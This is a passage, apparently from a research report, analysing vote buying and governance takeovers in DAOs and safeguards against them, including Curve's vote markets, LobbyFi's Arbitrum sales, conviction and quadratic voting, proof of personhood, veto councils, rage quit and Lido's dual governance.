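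The $1 offer in the earlier example works only while holders think their votes are unlikely to matter. If the developer can only offer a flat price for a yes vote, it must spend about $20,000 to be certain of success, enough to compensate two neighbours in full. Even at that price, a developer who gains $25,000 can buy a decision that costs the neighbours $30,000. Competition also raises the price. Dal Bó finds that free capture disappears when several buyers make offers, though it can survive if entering the contest costs even a little. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) models an election in which two parties take turns bidding for votes.

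DAOs come fairly close to Dal Bó's assumptions, since on-chain votes are public and anonymous holders have little reputation to protect. But the vote markets described below make simpler offers, so the $3 takeover is a theoretical minimum, not a price that anyone is known to have paid. The proof doesn't assume that voters are human, so it would also apply to AI agents that accept side payments.

### Curve, Convex and Votium

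The largest of these markets developed around Curve, an exchange for tokens meant to hold a stable value. Curve gives newly created CRV, its governance token, to people who deposit money in its trading pools. CRV holders vote on how to divide the new tokens among the pools. To vote, they must lock their CRV for up to four years, which is supposed to make them care about Curve's future.

Convex, the intermediary that locks CRV for its users, lets holders of its own token, CVX, decide how to vote with that CRV if they lock their CVX for only 16 weeks. Votium adds a third layer by paying holders of locked CVX or CRV to vote for particular pools. The people who fund these payments don't have to lock any tokens.

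Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan (2023), in *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model*, traced these payments on the ledger. Between September 2021 and March 2023, projects paid voters $248 million through Votium. Frax, which issues a token meant to stay worth one dollar, paid the most. It spent about $104 million, or 41% of all payments to CVX holders, to attract new CRV to the pools that traded its token.

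Frax held only 0.1% of the CRV locked at Curve. Over the period, that stake gave it 17 million votes, while its payments through Votium bought an estimated 6.7 billion. The votes bought through Votium cost about 1.5 cents each, compared with 2.2 cents for votes Frax obtained by buying and locking CVX. This comparison overstates the savings from using Votium, because Frax still owned the CVX and could keep voting with it.

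After the first eight votes, the correlation between a pool's share of the payments and its share of the votes was 0.99. Lloyd and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the payments caused the votes. Some voters had deposits in the pools they voted for, and some would have voted the same way without payment. But voters who chase the best rate would produce almost exactly this pattern, because a pool with few votes relative to its payments pays more per vote until others switch to it. Votium also switches votes for holders who delegate to it. *Stablecoins* (2025), a survey of stablecoin research, adds that Votium can pay people according to how they voted because the votes are public.

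Payments increased turnout, but only in the votes where voters were paid. In Convex's reward votes, 1,124 addresses holding 95% of the locked CVX took part, while its other votes drew an average of 77 addresses. At Curve, 2,555 addresses took part in reward votes, but proposals to add new pools to the reward scheme drew an average of 24.

### Sharing out rewards and spending a treasury

A purchased reward vote can do only limited damage. The amount of new CRV doesn't depend on the result, so at worst it goes to pools that pay voters well but do little for Curve. Depositors in other pools get less, and holders who don't vote see their tokens diluted for little benefit. But holders soon vote on the allocation again, and bidding between rival projects should push payments to voters up towards what the rewards are worth.

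A treasury vote may risk everything the DAO owns, and the members can't vote the money back. Usually only one party stands to gain a large sum, so nobody bids against it for votes. A market that works tolerably well for Curve's rewards may therefore be dangerous if it also sells votes on who controls the funds.

In 2022, buyers paid for votes on how Tribe DAO would use its treasury. In April a thief took $80 million from lending pools that the DAO managed. Members first voted to compensate the victims in full, then narrowly reversed the decision after the core team raised legal concerns. Two of the victims, Frax and Olympus DAO, had together lost about $21 million. Colebrander and Nave's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* reports that Frax and Olympus publicly offered token holders about 10 cents per token, over $9 million in total, to support compensation. In September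 the members approved compensation, and the DAO began to wind down.

Colebrander and Nave present this as possibly altruistic vote buying, because it made a DAO honour its first decision. The buyers also stood to recover more than twice what they offered. Whatever their motives, they asked holders to sell votes on money that belonged to all members, including those who did not sell their votes.

### LobbyFi and the Arbitrum election

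LobbyFi sells votes on ordinary proposals and elections. Token holders delegate their votes to it and can withdraw them at any time. For each proposal or election it lists, LobbyFi offers the whole block of votes at a fixed price or auctions it to the side that bids most. If the bids don't reach a minimum, LobbyFi uses the block to abstain, which still counts towards the quorum. LobbyFi's staff decide which proposals and elections to list and what to charge. They say they refuse to sell votes on harmful proposals and vote against them instead.

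LobbyFi's main market is Arbitrum, whose delegates are unusually active. In early 2025 a single wallet delegated about 18 million ARB, the governance token, to LobbyFi, raising LobbyFi's share of the votes on a typical proposal from about 1% to 10%. Over the following weeks, LobbyFi offered this voting power for between 0.45 and 18.85 ether (ETH), always less than 1% of the tokens' value.

That April, Arbitrum's members elected a committee to oversee OpCo, a new body that would carry out the DAO's strategy. Twelve candidates stood for three seats. LobbyFi's forum post about the sale, *OpCo*, valued the pay and bonus for a seat at about 66 ETH and priced the votes at 5 ETH. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that a buyer known as hitmonlee.eth paid the 5 ETH (about $10,000 at the time) for 19.3 million votes and used them to support one candidate.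 The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million, so the buyer paid roughly 0.15% of their value. The candidate said the votes were unsolicited.

The candidate lost. Participants in *DAO Discussion*, the forum debate that followed, calculated that the purchased votes had lifted the candidate into the top five but not the top three. If there had been five seats, the purchase could have decided who won one of them. Some delegates therefore proposed capping the votes one voter could give a single candidate, with any excess going to the voter's other choices. A cap would have made LobbyFi's single block of votes less effective, but a large holder can avoid the cap by dividing tokens among several addresses.

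The DAO responded by dropping a rule that, since late 2024, had asked candidates who voted for themselves to support enough others to fill all the seats. Entropy, a firm that works on Arbitrum's governance, argued in *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures* that vote selling had made the rule impossible to enforce, because a candidate could buy votes anonymously while honest rivals obeyed it. Entropy proposed letting candidates cast all their votes for themselves, and the members ratified the revised code. In the current version, *The ArbitrumDAO Code of Conduct* (2026), the DAO expects people to disclose conflicts of interest before voting but does not ban vote buying. Members who repeatedly fail to disclose a conflict can lose a paid governance role, but this penalty does not affect anonymous buyers who have no such role.

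LobbyFi later sold its votes in a more sensitive election, for Arbitrum's Security Council. The council's 12 members can make emergency changes to the network and veto proposals if nine of them agree. The security firm blockful bought the votes for 1.4 ETH and announced the purchase as a test. In *Governance Security*, blockful said that it would resign if elected and that the best outcome would be for delegates to defeat it. Delegates with votes remaining then defeated it.

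Entropy criticised blockful for risking Arbitrum's credibility to publicise a known weakness. The firm replied that it had warned the Arbitrum Foundation months earlier, and that the foundation had considered the risk too low to fund more work. The test showed that delegates could respond to a purchase they knew about, though a forum member pointed out that an attacker might not have announced it. The test also casts doubt on LobbyFi's screening. Colebrander and Nave had thought it unlikely that LobbyFi would sell votes on strategically sensitive matters, but it sold votes on who could veto an attack.

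### Arguments over open markets

Defenders of these markets argue that a DAO can't stop people from selling something they own, and that a ban would push sales into private chats, whereas LobbyFi's sales are public. Several delegates at Arbitrum said they would not have known who had bought votes in the committee election, or for whom, if the sales had been private. One proposed encouraging more buyers and sellers to compete, so that votes would no longer be so cheap.

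Buying votes also resembles lobbying, which most democracies allow, and it lets people show how strongly they feel. If a decision matters a lot to a few members and hardly at all to the rest, a payment can leave everyone better off. Colebrander and Nave suggest that vote buying could also give weight to expert advice. In June 2023 the risk modeller Gauntlet advised Aave to stop lending against CRV because Curve's founder had borrowed heavily against it. Members refused, then agreed in August after CRV's price collapsed and Aave came close to large losses. Someone could have bought enough votes to get the advice adopted in June. But the founder had far more money at stake than Gauntlet and could have bid for the same votes.

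Passive holders can also earn income from these markets, though LobbyFi's holders have earned very little. Colebrander and Nave calculate that they would have made 2.7% in the first quarter of 2025 if every listed block had sold at its fixed price. Actual fixed-price sales came to 5.2 ETH, a return of about 0.2%. Over 92% of the delegated tokens came from one wallet, so most of that income belonged to a single holder.

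LobbyFi's prices are also a poor measure of what a decision is worth. Its staff set them, usually at about 1% of what an identifiable beneficiary stands to gain, and few buyers use the auctions. Even a competitive price would mainly reflect how little each seller expects their own vote to matter, as in the $1 example.

The main objection is that only the sellers are paid, but everyone bears the cost. In that example, 4,999 holders lose $500 each and receive nothing. They could outbid the buyer, but they would have to pay repeatedly to keep what they already own, and each would prefer the others to pay. Unlike a lobbyist, who has to persuade somebody who will answer for the decision, a LobbyFi buyer doesn't need to persuade anyone.

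### Dark DAOs

A dark DAO is a hidden pool for buying votes. It pays members only if they vote as instructed. Outsiders can't see who has joined, so other voters can't respond as Arbitrum's delegates did to blockful.

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, built the first working prototype of a secret bribery system to test whether such bribery was technically possible on a large scale. They also built a version that is easier to use but hides less. They concluded that large-scale secret bribery was a realistic future danger but not a current one.

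Austgen and colleagues argue that how a briber operates depends on how concentrated the votes are. A briber can privately approach three delegates who hold a majority, but buying votes from thousands of holders requires a system that can deal with strangers who have no reason to trust a promise of payment. Spreading a DAO's tokens widely therefore makes private deals harder but gives bribers more reason to build such a system. Austgen and colleagues also assume that bribed voters want compensation for the full loss the outcome would cause them, however unlikely their vote is to matter. Small holders may settle for much less, so bribing a dispersed DAO could cost less than the model implies.

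Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no active dark DAO in 2024, and Colebrander and Nave later found no sign of one at Arbitrum. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since a successful one would be hard to detect.

### Secret ballots and receipts

When votes are secret, a buyer can't pay people according to how they voted. In Dal Bó's example, secrecy raises the developer's cost from $3 to about $20,000, because the developer can only reward voters based on the result. Secrecy also helps voters who haven't sold their votes. Fábrega and colleagues cite interviews in which DAO members admitted following influential figures to protect their reputations. They would have less reason to do so if nobody could see their votes.

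Like Illuvium, Arbitrum uses "shielded" voting in its elections. This hides votes until the ballot closes, but Arbitrum then publishes them, so a buyer can still check whether a seller kept their word. LobbyFi sold its votes in the committee election even though that ballot was shielded. Voters also have to trust whoever holds the decryption keys not to read the votes early.

Entropy compared shielded elections at Arbitrum with earlier public ones. The shielded elections drew about as many large voters as the public ones (an average of 44, compared with 41), but the share of votes cast in the last 24 hours rose from 42% to 51%. Entropy thought a change in the voting timetable might explain some of the increase.

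Vote buyers can demand proof of how someone voted before paying, so even permanent secrecy isn't enough if voters can provide that proof. Receipt-free voting prevents them from providing it. A polling booth does this by letting people mark their ballots alone and leave without a copy. Online, the best-known attempt is Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, or MACI, which Buterin proposed in 2019. Voters send encrypted votes to a coordinator and can secretly replace them later, so a vote shown to a buyer may not be the one that counts. The coordinator publishes a mathematical proof that the count is correct, without revealing individual votes, so voters don't have to trust the coordinator to count honestly. However, the coordinator can read every vote and could help a buyer check them. clr.fund, which distributes donations to Ethereum projects, has used MACI to make bribery harder.

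Receipt-free voting doesn't prevent payments that depend on the result, or help if sellers hand over control of their votes before the ballot. LobbyFi's customers buy votes that holders have already delegated, so they don't need proof from the holders.

Secrecy also makes representatives less accountable. Suppose each of Dal Bó's neighbours would lose another $5,000 if seen to vote yes, perhaps because they represent other residents. The developer would have to spend about $15,000 even with payments for decisive votes, and a secret ballot would remove that deterrent. Dal Bó concludes that secrecy works best where voters mainly fear the decision, as in general elections, and that public voting works best where they mainly fear the reaction to their own vote, as in legislatures. By the same reasoning, a DAO might hide the votes of ordinary holders and publish those of delegates.

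Hiding a large holder's vote is difficult because the vote total can reveal it. If somebody has 40 of 100 tokens and a proposal gets 65 votes, they must have supported it, since everyone else has only 60. In many DAOs, secrecy would therefore work least well for the few large holders a briber most wants to reach.

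## Votes that are locked, earned or tied to a person

Most of the attackers described so far relied on acquiring votes quickly, and some sold them just as quickly. A DAO can slow both steps by changing what a vote is. It can also stop selling votes, or count people instead of tokens.

### Locked votes

In 15 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, holders must lock their tokens in a contract before they can vote. Six of these DAOs release tokens only after a wait, typically one or two weeks, during which the tokens carry no votes. In the other nine, holders choose how long to lock their tokens, and a longer lock gives them more votes.

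At Curve, where locks can last four years, a holder's votes depend on both the amount and the duration, and decline steadily as the lock runs out, as Wango and colleagues explain:

*votes = tokens locked × years left on the lock ÷ 4*

Someone who locks 1,000 tokens for four years starts with 1,000 votes and has 750 a year later, unless they extend the lock. Locking the same 1,000 tokens for one week gives them about 5 votes. Making a proposal requires 2,500 votes, according to Eisermann and colleagues, so a proposer needs 2,500 tokens locked for four years or 10,000 locked for one year.

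A raider who wants full voting weight at Curve must therefore keep the tokens for years after the purpose of the votes is known. Pahari and colleagues found that buying tokens had not given anyone control of a DAO with locked votes. That is encouraging, but they studied large, active DAOs, where votes tend to be expensive.

Locking voting tokens raises the cost of an attack by at most the price of the tokens. The attacker at Neutron had to stake tokens to vote, but they were so cheap that losing their full price would hardly have mattered. At BonkDAO, the attacker apparently resold the voting tokens soon after the theft. A lock there would have put up to $4.4 million at risk, which is a much stronger deterrent but still less than the $20 million the attacker stood to gain.

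Honest holders also have to choose between voting and being free to sell. In the median DAO that requires a lock, holders had locked 27.4% of outstanding tokens.

Many holders avoid this choice by using an intermediary. Angle, Balancer, Curve and Frax share profits among locked holders in proportion to their votes, which makes long locks attractive even to people with no interest in voting. Convex and similar services lock users' tokens for the maximum period, keep renewing the lock and take a share of the profits. For each token, the user gets a claim that earns income and can be traded at any time but carries no vote. The intermediary doesn't convert claims back into tokens, so users who want to leave must sell their claims, often at a large discount.

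The intermediaries keep the votes. Convex's 53% of the votes at Curve is enough to pass a proposal alone, since Curve requires 51%. In September 2025, Convex also held 46% of the votes at Frax, while Stake DAO held 57% at Angle and Aura held 65% at Balancer.

Lloyd and colleagues show how Convex's votes at Curve follow those of CVX holders, who need to lock their tokens for only 16 weeks. If Convex cast all its votes for the winning side, whoever controlled just over half of the locked CVX could decide a vote at Curve without locking tokens for four years.

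### Conviction voting

Under conviction voting, a member's tokens count for more the longer they support the same proposal. *Hybrid-DAOs* (2024) gives a formula that amounts to:

*conviction = tokens × (1 − e^(−rate × time))*

The DAO sets the rate. At 0.1 per day, 1,000 tokens count as 95 after one day, 503 after a week and 950 after 30 days. A member who switches to another proposal starts again from zero.

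This makes late swings much harder. At the same rate, the 563,591 votes cast in the last 34 minutes of Compound's Proposal 289 would have counted as at most about 1,300, and the proposal would have failed by a wide margin.

The delay also weakens defenders who notice a proposal late. Suppose an attacker supports a proposal for six days, and opponents start voting against it one day before voting closes. If opposition builds at the same rate as support, the opponents need nearly five times as many tokens as the attacker. Conviction voting works best where members check new proposals promptly, and many DAOs can't rely on members to do this.

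*Hybrid-DAOs* also objects that large holders still have more influence, and that members may stick with a choice they no longer like because they would lose the weight they have built up if they switched. An attacker with enough money can also build up weight by waiting.

MakerDAO members can leave their votes in place indefinitely, and a new proposal wins when it has more votes than the current one. But a vote's weight doesn't depend on its age, so newly acquired tokens count in full immediately.

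The designers of Currynomics, a token system with a financial focus, chose conviction voting for its DAO. According to *Designing a Token Economy* (2026), they wanted accountability and security, and considered conviction voting a comparatively simple way to reward commitment. They rejected reputation-based voting because it would have required a separate system for assessing members. Their choice shows that conviction voting is practical enough to adopt, but provides little evidence of how well it would withstand a real attack.

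### Votes that cannot be sold

DXdao, another of the 48 DAOs, gives its members votes they cannot transfer. A raider can't buy these votes on an exchange or borrow them, and no exchange can collect them as customer deposits.

Pahari and colleagues report that DXdao's largest voter had about 5% of the votes. It would take about 11 members of that size to form a majority, while ten or fewer members are enough in most of the other DAOs. DXdao also lets anyone make a proposal, even someone with no votes, and has no veto holder. These rules would be very risky in a DAO where an outsider could buy a majority.

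*An Empirical Study on Snapshot DAOs* (2022) describes communities in which people earn reputation by voting, working on projects or supplying funds, and then use it as voting power. Whoever decides what counts as a contribution could favour allies. DXdao has no overall cap on its voting tokens, so a majority might be able to entrench itself by creating more. The study also found that communities typically measure reputation by the number of governance tokens a member holds, which means it can still be bought.

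A ban on transfers doesn't stop bribery either, because a member can still vote as a buyer asks or give the buyer the key to their account. The member may have less reason to refuse than an ordinary token holder, because a vote with no market price can't lose value when the DAO is harmed. Members of such a DAO need some other stake in its future, such as their jobs, reputations or money invested in it.

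### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets members buy votes, but each additional vote costs more than the last. Buying *n* votes costs *n²* credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The *n*th vote costs 2*n* − 1 credits. In theory, members keep buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to them, so those who care more about a decision buy more votes.

A DAO can apply the same idea to tokens by giving each holder votes equal to the square root of their tokens, as Synthetix does. Someone with 10,000 tokens then has 100 votes and someone with 100 tokens has 10, so holding 100 times the tokens gives only ten times the votes.

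Under quadratic voting, a large holder can gain votes by pretending to be many small ones. With 100 credits, one identity can buy 10 votes. If the same person divides the credits among 100 identities, each can buy one vote, for a total of 100. In general, *c* credits divided equally among *k* identities buy √(*c* × *k*) votes.

| Identities sharing 100 credits | One credit, one vote | Quadratic voting | One identity, one vote |
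|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Quadratic voting works as intended only if the DAO can tell that each account belongs to a different person, and not to one person with many addresses or AI agents. Even then, someone could give 100 real people one credit each and pay them to vote as instructed.

### Proof of personhood

Proof-of-personhood systems try to give each human exactly one account. Some check identity documents, some ask members to verify one another, and some scan people's bodies. World ID, for instance, scans irises with a device called the Orb. None of these methods is foolproof, and World ID's developer concedes in its white paper that determined attackers may be able to fool the Orb.

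Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, studied Idena, a blockchain that launched in 2019 with one vote and one reward per person. Every one to three weeks, all users had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes. Bots couldn't solve the puzzles at the time, though the paper warns that newer AI models might be able to. Since everyone took the test at once, hardly anyone could pass it for more than one account.

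Idena also discouraged people from selling their accounts. It locked 20% of each account's rewards, and withdrawing them cancelled the account. A buyer could never be sure that the seller wouldn't withdraw the rewards and make the account worthless.

Operators on Idena got around this by paying real people to keep passing the test and share their keys, which gave the operators control of their accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled about 40% of the accounts and received almost half of the rewards, and three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. Participants could earn only $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work per round, so an operator didn't need to offer much. Nikulin founded Idena and had little reason to exaggerate its failure, which makes these findings more credible.

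Idena had largely solved the problem of fake people, but voters must also decide for themselves. A better puzzle or scanner wouldn't stop others from controlling their votes. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that preventing this control is essentially the same problem as preventing collusion.

Identity checks can also put off honest voters. Goldfinch, a lending project, lets anyone hold its tokens but requires an identity check before they can vote, and holders had registered only 0.43% of its tokens. At Nexus Mutual, which requires the check before anyone can hold tokens, the figure was 72%. The checks make voters easier to hold responsible, but both projects still count votes by token, so voters don't have equal votes.

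### Optimism's Citizens' House

Optimism, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, gave verified people a formal role in governance alongside token holders. Its Token House counts votes by token, while its Citizens' House gave each member one vote. Optimism's *Citizens' House Overview* lists protecting the Token House from capture as one of the second chamber's goals.

The Optimism Foundation chose the first 24 citizens, and later invitations raised the number to 71 and then 146. Optimism's *Citizens' House History and Evolution* reports that the foundation found no significant differences between these citizens and a random sample of the community. Both groups were mainly enthusiasts with time for governance, while the developers who depended most on the network were often too busy to take part.

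In June 2025, *Governance in Season 8* (Cuesta Cañada, 2025) announced public criteria for three groups of citizens: blockchains built with Optimism's software, applications that run on them, and individual users. Optimism's *Eligibility Framework and Principles* provided for at least 15 blockchains, at least 100 applications and up to 1,100 users. Users had to prove their personhood through World ID or a service called Passport. They also needed an account that was about a year old and had been used regularly in at least three of the previous six months, so an attacker couldn't qualify by creating new accounts just before registration.

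Even so, the foundation reviewed users by hand and could suspend anyone it suspected of having several accounts. In autumn 2025 *Governance Update #11* announced that Optimism was adding several outside detection models. These checks probably made multiple accounts harder to maintain, but also gave the foundation considerable say over who could vote.

The voting weights limited what fake users could achieve. Optimism (2025) set up a joint ballot in June and then cancelled it. The ballot gave token delegates half of the total weight and each group of citizens a sixth, so an attacker who took every seat in the user group would still have had only a sixth of the vote. But each user's vote counted for very little. With 15 blockchains and 1,100 users voting, one blockchain would have had as much weight as 73 users.

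Citizens could still matter when a decision needed more than a bare majority. In January 2026 token holders approved a plan to spend half the network's revenue buying back OP, the governance token. The Defiant's *Optimism Voters Approve OP Buyback Plan Tied to Superchain Revenue* reports that the plan also needed 60% in a joint vote. Under the 2025 weights, token delegates could not have reached 60% without some support from citizens.

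Both chambers could also veto software changes, which otherwise passed automatically. Agora, the company that runs Optimism's voting website, lists six joint votes of this kind. Opposition ranged from 0.3% to 3.57%, far below the 17% needed for a veto. The foundation submitted all six proposals, and there is no sign that any was an attack, so the veto remained untested against a hostile proposal. The low opposition could mean that citizens were satisfied or that they weren't paying attention.

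In June 2026 the foundation paused the Citizens' House indefinitely. Optimism's *Governance Update #12* describes participation among its three groups as "low and decreasing". It suggests that these groups may need votes less because they can now more freely decline upgrades or run the software themselves. One forum member worried that token holders would gradually capture the organisation without a second chamber to balance them.

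Token holders then approved changes to the operating manual by about 22.3 million votes to 0.2 million. Nobody has shown that the foundation or the token holders closed the chamber for private gain, but its closure shows that a check offers little protection if the people it is meant to restrain can remove it. Software changes now go to token holders alone, who can veto them with 20% opposition.

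## Delay, veto and exit after a vote

A hostile proposal that has won its vote can still fail if someone cancels it, refuses to carry it out, or removes the assets before it takes effect. Pahari and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the 28 recorded incidents. They classify 16 as governance attacks, meaning that different rules would have prevented them. They attribute the other 12 to flaws in the underlying service, members who didn't check what they were approving, or bribery, which they think no voting rules can eliminate.

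Six of the 16 attacks exploited bugs in voting contracts. In the other ten, the attacker acquired tokens. Five of these ten attacks failed, and in all five a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Yuan Finance had a veto holder who didn't act, and it lost $282,000 in one of the five successful attacks, in September 2021.

Ten cases can't prove much. If the other four DAOs that lost had no veto holder, which Pahari and colleagues imply but don't state, the results look like this:

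| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could stop the proposal | 5 | 1 |
| Nobody could | 0 | 4 |

If veto holders made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Moving a single failed attack to the bottom row raises that to 10%, and one may belong there. Feichtinger and colleagues credit luck and improvisation, not a veto, with saving Indexed Finance from two attackers in November 2023. The first attacker bought too few tokens. The second withdrew in return for about $10,000 after members threatened to pass a proposal that would have permanently locked everyone out of the assets. Members gave control to a multisig only afterwards. Pahari and colleagues don't list their ten cases, so it is unclear whether Indexed is one of the five failures.

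The veto holders may not have needed to act in all five, either, because members could have voted some of the proposals down. A DAO that has appointed a veto holder probably has people who follow its votes closely, and they would make an attack harder even without the veto.

In 15 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues reviewed, nobody was responsible for stopping a malicious proposal, and nine of the 24 that vote on-chain had no delay before execution. Thirty-eight of the DAOs allow someone to cancel a proposal, but in at least five of these only the proposer can do so, which doesn't help when the proposer is the attacker.

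The sample dates from May 2024, and some of the DAOs have changed their rules since. Compound, for example, added a veto holder that August. The sample also excludes DAOs that had not voted in the previous six months, so the figures provide little evidence about neglected organisations, such as several that attackers targeted in 2026.

### Waiting before execution

A timelock only delays a proposal, which gives depositors time to withdraw their money and a veto holder, if there is one, time to cancel it. Term Finance, the lending service that lost $8.5 million in August 2026, had a delay but nobody who could cancel the proposal. BlockSec (2026), a security firm, adds that almost no token holders took part in Term Finance's votes. Depositors could therefore protect themselves only by noticing the proposal and withdrawing in time.

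A delay protects a DAO's treasury even less, because members usually can't withdraw its money the way depositors can withdraw their own. Members can sell their tokens, but that passes the loss on to the buyers.

If a proposal executes as soon as voting ends, even an alert veto holder has no time to block it. Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* (2026) counts at least seven takeovers between 9 June and 6 August 2026, and lists immediate execution as one reason such attacks keep working.

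For any of these safeguards to help, somebody has to be quick enough:

*time to notice + time to respond < time left before execution*

Members can take so long to notice a malicious proposal that little time is left to stop it. In July 2022 an attacker tried to take the $3.1 million treasury of Yam Finance. According to The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022), the attacker submitted the proposal in a way that made it hard to spot, and nobody noticed it for two days. The proposal had reached its quorum by the time the team stopped it. Yam had faced a similar attempt seven months earlier, so its members had some reason to be watching.

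In August 2026, Binance's monitoring flagged a proposal at an unnamed DAO with fewer than 48 hours left. According to Faridi, Binance told the project's team to gather votes against it and asked other exchanges that listed the token to suspend deposits, so that an attacker would have trouble selling anything stolen. Members then voted the proposal down, and the DAO lost nothing.

Nobody used a veto in this case, so the useful delay was the remaining voting time. The account comes from Binance, which said outside security firms had missed the threat. If that is right, the DAO was lucky, because its members hadn't appointed Binance to watch their votes and Binance had no duty to do so.

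A longer wait gives everyone more time, and Feichtinger and colleagues point out that it also raises the attacker's risk. If a proposer must stay above the threshold until execution, the attacker has to hold the tokens for longer and bear any fall in their price. This safeguard also depends on somebody noticing when the proposer drops below the threshold. The first attacker at Indexed Finance sold the tokens before voting ended, so anyone could have cancelled the proposal, but nobody did.

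A longer wait also delays honest decisions. A lending service may need to change its rules within hours when the price of its collateral collapses, and waiting a week could cost its depositors more than an attack would.

### Veto holders

Venus, a lending service, also faced a hostile proposal in September 2021, the month of the attack on Yuan. A majority of the votes supported giving the attacker's side control of the treasury, but Venus's veto holder cancelled the proposal and the treasury lost nothing. Pahari and colleagues conclude from Yuan's experience that veto holders have to track every open proposal and recognise the malicious ones before they are executed.

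In 11 of the 24 DAOs with on-chain voting, a particular address, usually a multisig's, can cancel a proposal. At the naming service ENS, for example, a proposal that passes waits two days before it takes effect, and during that time five of the eight members of a Security Council can cancel it (ENS, 2026).

The previous council, which ENS set up in 2024, needed only four signatures. Requiring a fifth makes the veto harder to misuse, but it also makes it more likely that the council will fail to act in time. If each member independently had a 70% chance of responding within two days, the council would collect four signatures 94% of the time, but five only 81% of the time. A member who is asleep, travelling or unsure whether a proposal is really an attack has the same effect as one who refuses to sign.

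According to alextnetto.eth, who proposed ENS's first council, ENS had earlier used a cruder defence, delegating 3.8 million tokens to a contract that can only vote against proposals. That may be why researchers later found that a single address held a majority of ENS's delegated votes. The contract made it more expensive to outvote the opposition, but alextnetto.eth considered it a short-term fix and wanted a way to cancel a proposal that had already passed.

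Pahari and colleagues argue that a veto holder would have discouraged the group behind Compound's Proposal 289 from trying. How much a veto deters depends on what a failed attempt costs. A vetoed proposal does no damage, so the token's price may not fall, and the attacker may be able to resell the tokens and try elsewhere.

Where votes are as cheap as they were at Term Finance, a veto can protect the money each time, but it won't stop people from trying. Members without a veto holder are worse off, because they have to turn out and pay fees to defeat every attempt.

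### Leaving with a share of the treasury

Some DAOs let members protect themselves without relying on a veto holder. Moloch, a DAO that launched in 2019 to fund work on Ethereum, popularised an exit right called "rage quit". Members who dislike a decision can give up their shares before it takes effect and receive the same fraction of the treasury. This limits what a hostile majority can take:

*most the attacker can take = treasury × (1 − fraction of tokens that leave in time)*

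Suppose an attacker holds 60% of the tokens in a DAO with $2 million. If all the other members leave, they take $800,000 with them, and the attacker is left with $1.2 million, which is the attacker's own share. If holders of only 10% of the tokens notice in time and leave, they take $200,000. The attacker gets the other $1.8 million, including $600,000 that belonged to members who didn't notice in time.

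A few alert people can save everyone's money with a veto, whereas rage quit protects only the members who notice the threat and withdraw their share. The rest remain in the group with the attacker.

Exit rights also keep votes from becoming far cheaper than the treasury they control, even if nobody notices an attack. Holders who can cash out at any time have little reason to sell their tokens for much less than their share of the treasury. However, anyone who finds cheap tokens can buy them just to cash out, which shrinks the budget of a project that other members want to continue.

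NounsDAO, which funds creative and software projects, has a slower form of exit. If enough token holders agree, they can split off into a new DAO and take their proportional share of the treasury. Feichtinger and colleagues report that a large fraction of the holders once did this, and that the new DAO then let each of them withdraw their money individually. Because a split takes time to organise, it mostly protects against attacks that members can see coming. The DAO, whose code an attacker exploited in 2016, had offered members a similar exit.

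MakerDAO has a more drastic exit for emergencies. A set of holders can shut down the whole system, after which holders can claim a share of its assets. This can protect the money from an attack already under way, but it also ends the project.

All these methods require assets that can be divided. A treasury of ether can be divided, but members of a lending service can't each take away a share of the power to decide what counts as collateral. Where a vote controls other people's deposits, it is the depositors who need a way to withdraw.

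### Lido's dual governance

Lido pools its users' ether and stakes it, which means committing it as security for the Ethereum network in return for rewards. Users get a token called stETH that represents their deposit. As The Block notes, only holders of a different token, LDO, can make or vote on proposals. Lido's users have far more money at stake than these voters do, and someone who captured the LDO vote could change the contracts that hold the deposits.

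An ordinary timelock might not give these users enough time to leave. They withdraw staked ether through a queue, so if many withdraw at once, a fixed delay can end before most of them are out. The forum post *LDO+stETH dual governance (continuation)* proposed a delay that grows with opposition. This was meant to make users' threat to leave credible, which would give LDO holders a reason to negotiate.

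LDO holders voted on the system in June 2025. Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* and its other guides describe how it works:

1. A proposal that has passed normally waits three days.
2. Users who object lock their stETH in an escrow contract. Once they have locked 1% of all stETH, the wait grows to between five and 45 days, depending on how much they lock.
3. LDO holders can use this time to cancel the proposal. The objectors can then unlock their tokens and stay.
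4. If the locked amount reaches 10%, a rage quit follows. Nothing can take effect until the objectors have exchanged their stETH for ether and left.

Users who lock the first 1% of funds therefore give everyone else more time, which they couldn't do under an ordinary rage quit. But when Runtime Verification, a firm that checks software mathematically, reviewed the design, Lido held about $33 billion, so users would have had to lock about $330 million within three days to reach 1%. That would take a few very large holders or a great many small ones. Users who still haven't noticed by the end of a rage quit get no further protection, because governance resumes once the objectors have left.

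The same mechanism lets a minority that objects to one proposal hold up all the others. *LIP-28*, the proposal that set these thresholds, specifies that LDO holders can keep approving proposals while users are objecting, but can't execute any of them. Runtime Verification proved that the delay ends within a fixed maximum time unless a rage quit begins, so users with less than 10% can't prolong a single objection forever. The proof covers only how the contracts behave, so it can't establish whether enough users would notice a hostile proposal within three days.

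| Safeguard | Who has to notice | What they have to do | How long they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelock alone | Each depositor | Withdraw their own money | Usually one to three days |
| Security Council at ENS | At least five of its eight members | Sign a cancellation | Two days |
| Rage quit | Each member | Exchange their tokens for a share of the treasury | Until the proposal takes effect |
| Lido's dual governance | Holders of 1% of stETH | Lock their tokens, which gives other users time to join them | Three days, then five to 45 more |

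### A new ruler and a new target

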